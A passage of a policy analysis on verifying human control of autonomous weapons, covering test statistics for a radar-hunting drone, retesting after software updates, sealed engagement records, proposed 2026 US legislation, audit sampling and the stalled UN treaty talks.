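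The public has also lost access to the office's findings. On July 30, 2026, the office removed links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that thinks the removal broke federal law. Warren and Norcross quote a provision that requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of any restricted report. The provision does not mention a website, so the department might comply while keeping the reports offline. The Pentagon defended the cuts to the office as a way to save money, Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*.

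Section 212 of the negotiated 2027 defense bill in the U.S. House of Representatives is titled "Deputy Directors of Operational Test and Evaluation; availability of annual reports." In the June version, the House's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the section's title mentioned only the deputy directors. The added words are probably a response to the missing reports. It is unclear whether the section restores any of the lost positions or money. Another section creates a repository for test data, which may address GAO's concern that the office depends on a contractor for its data.

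### What a series of clean trials proves

Even a fully staffed office is limited in what it can prove by testing. Testers might want to show that the radar-hunting drone attacks the wrong object on fewer than 1 mission in 1,000. If they fly it many times and it never makes that mistake, its true error rate could still be higher than that.

If the drone's true failure rate is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers usually look for the failure rate at which a clean series would be so lucky that it happened only 5 percent of the time:

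(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. To lower the bound to 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

| Clean trials in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Average wrong attacks in 200 launches at that rate |
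|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 52 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 19 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 6 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2 |

The bound is the highest failure rate that the trials cannot rule out, not an estimate of how often the drone fails. A drone that completes 30 trials without a failure might be nearly perfect, but it might also attack the wrong object almost once in ten missions.

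The test can also fail weapons that meet the standard. A drone that fails once in 3,000 missions has a third of the failure rate the standard allows, yet it has about a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. If testers allow one failure, they need about 4,740 trials to support the same claim. They have to set such rules beforehand, because a program that could repeat the series until a drone passed would eventually approve a bad one.

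Some standards require far fewer trials. Senator Slotkin's bill would let the secretary waive the bill's limits for a weapon that errs no more often than trained people do. If operators made 4 mistakes in 100 trials, about 75 trials without an error would put the upper bound on the drone's error rate at 4 percent. But after only 100 trials, the operators' true error rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 10 percent, so the comparison would be weak.

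Most test programs are too small to rule out rare accidents. American Patriot batteries shot down about one in 20,000 friendly flights during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. To rule out a rate that high before the war, testers would have needed roughly 60,000 passes by friendly aircraft without a mistaken engagement.

### Which trials count

The bound on the drone's failure rate depends on what testers count as a trial. If only one in ten test flights passes a civilian radar, 3,000 flights give the drone 300 chances to attack one by mistake. The bound on its failure rate per encounter with a civilian radar is then 1 percent, ten times the 0.1 percent bound per flight.

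The trials also have to be independent. Testers could fly 100 missions at each of 30 sites and report 3,000 trials without a failure. But if the drone's success depends mainly on features of the site, such as how nearby hills reflect radar signals, repeat flights at the same site add little evidence. In the worst case, the 3,000 flights count as only 30 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is close to 10 percent.

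Realistic trials are expensive because they need aircraft, trained crews, working radars, jammers and a large empty area. If each flight cost $50,000, 3,000 flights would cost $150 million and, at ten a day on one range, take 300 days. Jamming is hard to arrange in the United States because it can disrupt civilian aircraft and phones. The House committee's bill would order the department to set up test corridors for small drones and to identify the legal and policy obstacles to jamming satellite navigation there (U.S. House of Representatives).

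Testers can lower the cost by flying the drone's sensor past many radars on one flight without attacking any of them. They can also run millions of missions in simulation, which the Coons-Reed bill and the HALO Act encourage. A million clean simulated missions would put the bound at 3 in a million, but only in the simulation. If the programmers modeled airport radars incorrectly, the drone could pass every simulated mission and still attack a real airport, so testers still need real flights to check the simulation.

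### Why a good result can expire

The bound applies to future missions only if they resemble the trials. A drone might complete 3,000 trials over open desert without an error but attack the wrong object on 5 percent of missions near a port, where ships and buildings reflect signals and civilian radars are common. If commanders sent it to ports on one mission in ten, its overall failure rate would be at least 0.5 percent, five times the bound from the desert trials.

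An enemy will also look for conditions in which the drone fails. After the first few attacks, enemy troops might put a transmitter that imitates a military radar next to a hospital. The trials provide no failure rate for that trick, because how often it happens depends on the enemy. The HALO Act in the U.S. Senate addresses part of this problem by requiring tests with a realistic civilian presence and by having a separate team try to manipulate the weapon. Engineers can fix a weakness that the team finds, but if it finds none, reviewers learn only that one group with limited time could not fool the drone, and they cannot convert that result into a failure rate.

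New software can invalidate earlier results even if the enemy and the terrain stay the same. When engineers retrain the drone to recognize a new enemy radar, they change the numerical settings it uses to classify every signal. The new version may recognize the new radar but start mistaking a weather radar for an older enemy radar. The 3,000 clean trials tested the earlier version, so they can't rule out this error in the new one.

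### When an update needs a new test

Repeating 3,000 flights after each update would be impossible. A drone that received new software every week would go through 156 versions in the three years that a verification lasts under the Coons-Reed bill. The directive and the bills therefore contain provisions meant to separate important updates from minor ones.

| Rule | When a changed weapon needs a new check | What the check involves |
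|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | When its algorithms, targets or other listed features "substantially differ" from those approved | Both senior reviews |
| Coons-Reed bill | A "substantially similar variant" keeps its verification; other changes need "appropriate" tests | Tests as the testing director decides |
| HALO Act | When the same features "materially differ" | Both senior reviews, plus tests of later changes |
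| Kelly's bill | After a "significant" software update | Retesting to support the director's certificate |

None of these rules defines its key adjective, such as "material" or "similar". Under a strict reading of the HALO Act, each weekly retraining of the drone would require two rounds of review by three officials, or 312 signatures a year. The department would then either stop improving the drone or stop treating its updates as material. Under a lenient reading of the Coons-Reed bill, each week's version could keep the previous version's verification because the two are similar, however much the drone had changed since officials reviewed it.

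The Coons-Reed bill has separate testing duties that could catch such a drone, but they suit older kinds of software better. The bill would require testers to identify new "operating states," which are modes such as searching, attacking and flying home. If engineers changed the rules for switching between modes, the whole weapon might need another operational test. Retraining the drone's recognition software would not add a mode or change those rules. The drone would still switch from searching to attacking when it recognized a radar, but it might now mistake an airport's radar for a military one. A broader provision requires "appropriate" tests of any further changes, but only as the director orders, and an office with six people on its air warfare team may not order many.

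A better trigger would depend on how the update changes the drone's behavior. Testers could keep a library of 10,000 recorded signals, including many from civilian radars, and run each new version on all of them. This would take hours instead of months. They might require new flight tests if the drone classified more than 1 percent of the signals differently, or if it newly identified even one civilian radar as a target. Updates that only improved the battery or corrected a map label would pass without a review.

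Testers should compare each update with the last version that went through flight tests. If they compared it only with the previous week's version, ten updates that each changed 0.5 percent of the classifications could all pass a 1 percent limit while changing as much as 5 percent in total. Testers would also have to keep part of the library of recorded radar signals secret from the engineers, who might otherwise train the software to pass. They would need to add new recordings regularly, because an old library contains no signals from new enemy radars.

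Testers could use data from the field. According to Arms Control Today, the Senate committee's draft would create a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses, and the HALO Act would have the testing director run a similar one. If a drone nearly attacked a port's radar in March, testers could check every later version of the drone against the recorded radar signal.

Congress also has to allow for urgent corrections. If engineers find that the drone mistakes a common airport radar for a military one, waiting three months for tests would leave the dangerous version in use. The department could keep the drone away from airports until testers had checked the new version. That would be safer than waiving the tests, and commanders could keep using the drone elsewhere.

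### Testing whether people can stop it

Testers need to measure the operator's ability to stop a drone separately from the drone's reliability. A highly reliable drone can still be impossible to stop in time, and one that often chooses the wrong target can still be stopped if it gives its operator a minute and a clear picture.

For example, the drone might show its operator the radar it has chosen 12 seconds before impact. The command to abort takes 1 second to arrive, and the drone needs 3 seconds to pull out of its dive, which leaves the operator 8 seconds to notice a mistake and react. In 50 test attacks on civilian radars, mixed in with many attacks on genuine targets, the operators take a median of 5 seconds. But they take more than 8 seconds in 15 of the 50, so they stop only 70 percent of the mistaken attacks.

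If the drone chooses a civilian radar on 1 mission in 100, it will start 10 mistaken attacks in 1,000 missions. While the link works, its operators will stop about 7 of them and 3 will hit. If jamming cuts the link and the drone continues without it, all 10 will hit. A reliability test measures only how often the drone chooses the wrong target, but a law that requires human supervision depends just as much on how many of those attacks the operators can stop.

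Even that calculation assumes that operators catch every kind of mistake equally well. A civilian radar that the software misidentifies as military may look military to a person too, in which case the operators will stop fewer than 7. Operators also see fewer mistakes when the software improves, so testers cannot assume they will stay as alert after an upgrade.

Understanding the drone is a different skill from stopping it quickly. Testers could describe 20 situations to an operator, such as a lost link near the edge of the search area, and ask what the drone will do next. An operator who expects it to fly home when it will keep searching might launch it into a crowded area by mistake, and faster reactions would not prevent that.

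The bills require less than this. The Coons-Reed bill requires training that explains a weapon's abilities and limits, along with controls that trained operators can readily understand and use to switch its functions on and off. A crew could meet that standard in a classroom, with no attack under way. The HALO Act comes closer because it calls for benchmarks of "human-machine team performance" as well as reliability, but its test of whether operators have enough time is optional. None of the bills sets a minimum share of mistaken attacks that operators must be able to stop.

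The result would also depend on who operated the weapon during the test. The manufacturer's best pilots, rested and watching one drone each, would probably stop more mistaken attacks than an ordinary crew at the end of a night shift. Testers should use ordinary crews and give each operator as many drones as the military plans to assign in war. If a weapon passed with one operator for each drone, it would need another test before a commander put one operator in charge of ten.

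## Engagement records as evidence of human control

Tests can show that an operator is able to choose the radar-hunting drone's target, but not who chose it on a particular wartime mission. Taking the drone apart would not reveal this either, because a drone that waits for an operator's approval can have the same airframe, sensor, radio and warhead as one that attacks without approval. They differ only in their software and in what their crews do.

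In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann tried to solve this problem for a treaty banning autonomous weapons. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who favor such limits. They pointed out that inspectors could easily check a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles by looking at whether a vehicle has room for people. But if a treaty still allowed remotely controlled weapons, a military could make one fully autonomous by "throwing a (software) switch."

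Gubrud and Altmann thought it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option, and expected governments to find inspections of the software far too intrusive. A crew could also install different software after the inspectors left. They proposed checking individual attacks instead.

### The sealed record of one strike

Their treaty would require a person to select each target and decide to attack it, with narrow exceptions for defenses against incoming fire. The radar-hunting drone could fly only in a mode in which an operator designates the radar. For one such strike, their system would work roughly as follows:

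1. The operator and the responsible commander unlock the control console with physical keys that contain their identity codes.
2. The drone finds a radar. The console records everything it shows the operator, while a camera films the screen and the operator's hands.
3. The operator selects the radar at 2:05:10 p.m. and orders the attack at 2:05:40. The console saves both commands, along with the data from the moments before them, as the engagement record.
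4. A "glass box" on the console, so called because its design is public, stores a hash of the record and the time of the order.
5. The console's box sends the hash and time to a second box on the weapon, which separately notes when the weapon fires.
6. On their next visit, inspectors from the treaty organization check the boxes and copy the hashes. The military keeps the record itself.

A hash is a short code that a standard formula calculates from a file. One common formula, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. The same file always produces the same code, but changing a single pixel of the video produces a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to make a second file that matches a given code.

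If another government later alleges that the drone attacked on its own, the treaty organization can ask for the record. An inspector calculates the record's hash and compares it with the copy of the hash. If they match, the record is the one the console sealed at 2:05:40. The inspector can then check whose keys were in use, what the operator saw and which radar they selected. The order must also have come before the weapon fired. If the weapon's box contains the console's hash, the weapon and console were in contact.

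The military could withhold some details, such as how far the drone's sensor can see. But a single hash covers the whole record, so nobody could use it to verify one picture without having the rest of the record. Engineers could solve this by hashing the video, the map and the commands separately.

A stolen database of hashes would show how often each console ordered attacks, because a time is stored with each hash. Gubrud and Altmann expected such a database to reveal only "strings of gibberish," which is true only of the hashes themselves. The treaty organization could reduce the risk from the stored times by collecting one combined hash for each day.

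### What a genuine record can leave out

A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the record since the console sealed it, but the record could already have been false. If software chose the radar and generated the operator's commands, the glass box would seal those false commands too. The camera and keys make this harder, but an officer could lend someone a key, and a crew could stage the video. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove who gave a command. Still, faking a record before every attack would involve more people than editing a file afterward, and any of them might report it.

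The video would also show that an operator pressed a button, but not whether the operator was paying attention. The Israeli officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds approving each name on the Lavender list could have produced genuine records. Gubrud and Altmann would require commanders to have enough information to judge a target "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data." Taken literally, this requirement would rule out most modern sensors, since nobody can interpret a raw radio signal without software.

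Their proposal for the controls is more practical, because an inspector can look for actions in a record but not for a state of mind. When several targets are possible, the operator would have to take one unmistakable action to select a target and another to start the attack. They criticized the Pentagon's 2012 directive for leaving it unclear whether an operator must put a cursor on a target or may just say "Go."

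Engineers can make deletions visible by including in each record the hash of the one before it. If someone removes record 46, the hash in record 47 will no longer match the record before it. This doesn't help with attacks that were never recorded, which might happen if the crew used a console without a glass box, but inspectors could look for those by comparing the records with the inventory. If a unit received 200 drones, still has 140, and can show 52 engagement records and five crash reports, three drones are unaccounted for.

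The second glass box is better suited to a drone that fires missiles and flies home than to the radar-hunting drone, which destroys itself and the box along with its target. The radar-hunting drone could transmit its data just before impact, but not through heavy jamming. A recorder it dropped would probably land in enemy territory.

How much this matters depends on which rule inspectors are checking. Under the HALO Act's rule on lost communications, an operator must select the radar before the link fails, so the console would have a record of the selection. An inspector could compare the radar's position with satellite pictures of the wreckage, though this would be harder if the radar had moved. A looser rule that let the drone choose a radar after losing contact would be harder to check, because the console might contain only the launch order and the search area, and nothing would show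 why the drone attacked an airport.

### Records and incident reports in the 2026 bills

The 2026 bills adopt the engagement record but not the sealed hash. The Senate text of the HALO Act and section 1647 of the Senate committee's defense bill would both require records of target selection data, "decision logic" and operators' actions, and would create a central repository of incidents. The committee's Republican majority accepted most of this framework into its starting text, according to Arms Control Today.

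| | HALO Act | Section 1647 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the record duty | Applies to each covered weapon | Applies "to the maximum extent practicable" |
| Must records identify the accountable commander? | Yes | No |
| Protection against tampering | Senior officials must verify "secure logging" before fielding | No specific rule for records |
| Who runs the incident repository | Director of operational test and evaluation | Secretary of defense |
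| Incidents covered | Operational incidents, failures and unintended behavior | The same, plus near misses and failures of human control |
| Must personnel report incidents? | Not expressly | Yes, under procedures the secretary writes |

The HALO Act has the better rules for records, although "secure logging" could mean little more than a password. Its check on logging is part of the senior review, so it wouldn't cover weapons exempt from that review. Neither bill requires the department to give a copy or hash of the records to anyone outside it, or sets a retention period. Congress could require each unit to send hashes of its records to an outside office within a day and keep the records for ten years.

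"Decision logic" also needs a definition. The drone's recognition software may be a neural network, which turns a signal into a score through millions of calculations and doesn't list reasons. A useful record would contain the original signal, the score and the exact version of the software, so that investigators could rerun that software on the signal.

The Senate committee has the better rules for incidents. Personnel would have to report cases in which a weapon selected a target against the commander's intent, even if it never attacked. The requirement would also cover a supervised Patriot battery, because section 1647 exempts such weapons from record-keeping but not from incident reporting. If the software misidentified a friendly jet as a missile and the crew held its fire, the crew would still have to report the mistake.

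The section requires the secretary to model the repository on aviation safety reporting, as far as practicable. US pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a NASA program, and regulators generally do not penalize an accidental violation that the pilot reported promptly. People are more willing to report mistakes this way, but investigators may not be able to use the reports to discipline anyone. The department should therefore keep engagement records separate from the repository, so that a commander cannot shield an unlawful attack from investigation by reporting it as a safety incident.

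An incident reaches the repository only if somebody notices it. If the drone hits an airport's radar after losing its link, its crew may believe the mission succeeded. Inspectors would therefore need to examine ordinary missions as well as reported failures.

### Who could inspect the records

The HALO Act requires the technology and data in a weapon to be auditable by "relevant personnel of the Department" with the right security clearance. It also requires an annual report to Congress on gaps in the infrastructure for audits and forensics, so the department would have to disclose if it lacked the means to store its records. But neither the Act nor section 1647 assigns anyone outside the department to inspect the records.

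Another section of the Senate committee's defense bill orders such inspections for a neglected missile range at Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. It requires the Pentagon's inspector general to finish a review within 150 days of enactment and GAO to review the range every year through 2032. Congress could use similar wording for engagement records.

The armed services committees can demand documents, hold closed hearings and issue subpoenas, but they have too few staff to examine thousands of recordings. The inspector general has investigators who can visit units and question witnesses, but works inside the department. The secretary can block some of these investigations, and the president can dismiss the inspector general, as President Trump did in January 2025. GAO works for Congress, and the president cannot dismiss its director. GAO can sue a department that withholds records, except those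 on some intelligence activities.

The best arrangement would probably be for GAO to hold the hashes and choose which records to examine, while the inspector general's staff interviewed the crews. GAO would only inspect and report, so this would avoid the constitutional problem with the Coons-Reed bill's committee veto.

Much of the evidence would be classified, but both offices have staff with clearances. They could give the committees the details and publish only the number of records they examined and the share that failed. Some secret programs are open only to people on a special access list, so Congress would have to make sure that inspectors were on those lists.

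Contractors may hold part of the evidence. A drone's manufacturer might store flight data on its own servers and keep old versions of the software, while the military has the launch order and the crew's names. Investigators need both sets of records, and they could lose access to a contractor's data, as the Pentagon's testing office did.

Section 1637 of the Senate committee's bill would require AI contracts to preserve the government's "exclusive rights to access and use of all Government data." It does not define government data, so a manufacturer could claim that its software's internal scores belong to the company. Congress could settle this by defining the term to include engagement records and software versions. Section 1650 would require AI vendors to cite sources in the text and images that their software produces for the department. If a program recommended a building as a target,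 an inspector could then see whether the program had relied on an outdated database.

### What a sample of 60 records can show

Nobody could review every recording from a campaign with thousands of attacks, but inspectors could examine a random sample. The arithmetic is the same as for a series of test flights without a failure. If 5 percent of the attacks lacked valid authorization, the chance of drawing 60 valid records in a row would be

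0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

so a sample of 60 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one invalid authorization.

| Share of attacks without valid authorization | Chance that 60 records include at least one | Records needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 2% | 70% | 149 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |

A sample of 60 records is almost as informative about a campaign of 10,000 attacks as about one of 1,000, because the campaign's size matters little once it is much larger than the sample. If each record took four hours to review, a team of six could finish in a week.

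A sample of this size is good for detecting a widespread problem but poor for estimating how widespread it is. If inspectors found one invalid authorization among 60, the true share of invalid authorizations could be from well under 1 percent to about 9 percent. They would need to check more records before telling Congress how common the problem was.

These figures also assume that the records are complete and truthful. If 50 of the 1,000 attacks in a campaign lacked valid authorization but crews failed to record 40 of those, only 10 of the remaining 960 records would be invalid. A sample of 60 would then have about a 48 percent chance of including at least one. If the crews had instead entered false authorizations for all 50, inspectors who looked only at the paperwork would find nothing. Even with complete and truthful records, inspectors might miss some invalid authorizations. If they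 recognized 70 percent of those they saw, the chance of finding at least one would fall from 95 to 88 percent.

How inspectors draw the sample matters as much as its size. They should draw it from a single list of all attacks. If they instead visited six of 20 units at random and took ten records from each, they would have only a 30 percent chance of visiting a unit that was responsible for every unauthorized attack. GAO could sample from the full list by picking 60 hashes at random and asking for the matching records, so that no unit would know beforehand which attacks it would have to explain. If a unit could not produce a record, inspectors should count the missing record as a failure, because crews could otherwise discard records that would embarrass them.

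The law must also define a valid authorization. If it required only "appropriate" judgment, two inspectors could disagree about every record in the sample.

### Inspecting one's own forces and another country's

American inspectors would have several advantages over foreign ones. They could see classified material, visit a base without negotiating access, and compare a crew's account with maintenance logs, ammunition counts and messages. They could question people under oath, and anyone who lied to them could face prosecution. An operator who knew about a false record could report it without betraying the country to a foreign organization.

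Compliance with a US law would be easier to verify than compliance with a treaty, mainly because evidence about American forces is spread among people with different interests. A squadron that wanted to hide an unauthorized launch would need help from the depot that issued the drone and the headquarters that tracked it. A government violating a treaty could order all of them to give the same false account. It could also keep separate wartime software and show inspectors only the approved version.

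Treaty inspectors would therefore have to rely more on other evidence. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann call for routine inspections of the places where militaries develop, test, make and store remotely operated or nearly autonomous weapons. They expect national intelligence agencies to detect any violation large enough to be a serious strategic threat, since a powerful autonomous weapon would need extensive testing. That is plausible for a new swarm of aircraft but less convincing for a software update to a drone that a country already flies openly, especially if its engineers test mostly in simulation.

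A treaty can still be useful without strong verification. Gubrud and Altmann point out that governments regularly respect the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets and blinding lasers, which have no compliance measures. But those weapons offer less of an advantage than a drone that can keep hunting radars when jammed, so a government that suspected its enemy of cheating would be under more pressure to cheat too.

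One weakness of domestic inspections is that no foreign government could insist on them if the president, the secretary and the majority in Congress all preferred not to know how crews were using a weapon. But Congress can begin them without waiting for Russia or China to agree. The treaty that Gubrud and Altmann propose would need national laws in any case, because they want each country to penalize violations and make soldiers responsible for reporting them.

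### The UN talks after November 2026

The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November for a review conference, where they could have agreed to negotiate a binding treaty. International rules had wide support. On October 29, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). A Peruvian ambassador had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft treaty by 2028.

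The conference did not agree to this. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and other major military powers were able to block the negotiating mandate because the convention's 128 members decide by consensus. The United States preferred voluntary standards, while Russia argued that the existing law of war already covers these weapons. The members instead asked their group of government experts to draft an "instrument" during 2027 and 2028, and will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

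Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward." The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted a majority of the world's governments as supporting a treaty by the middle of the conference, though JURIST describes the 98 states more cautiously as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. Unless the rules change, the United States or Russia could block a binding text again in 2028.
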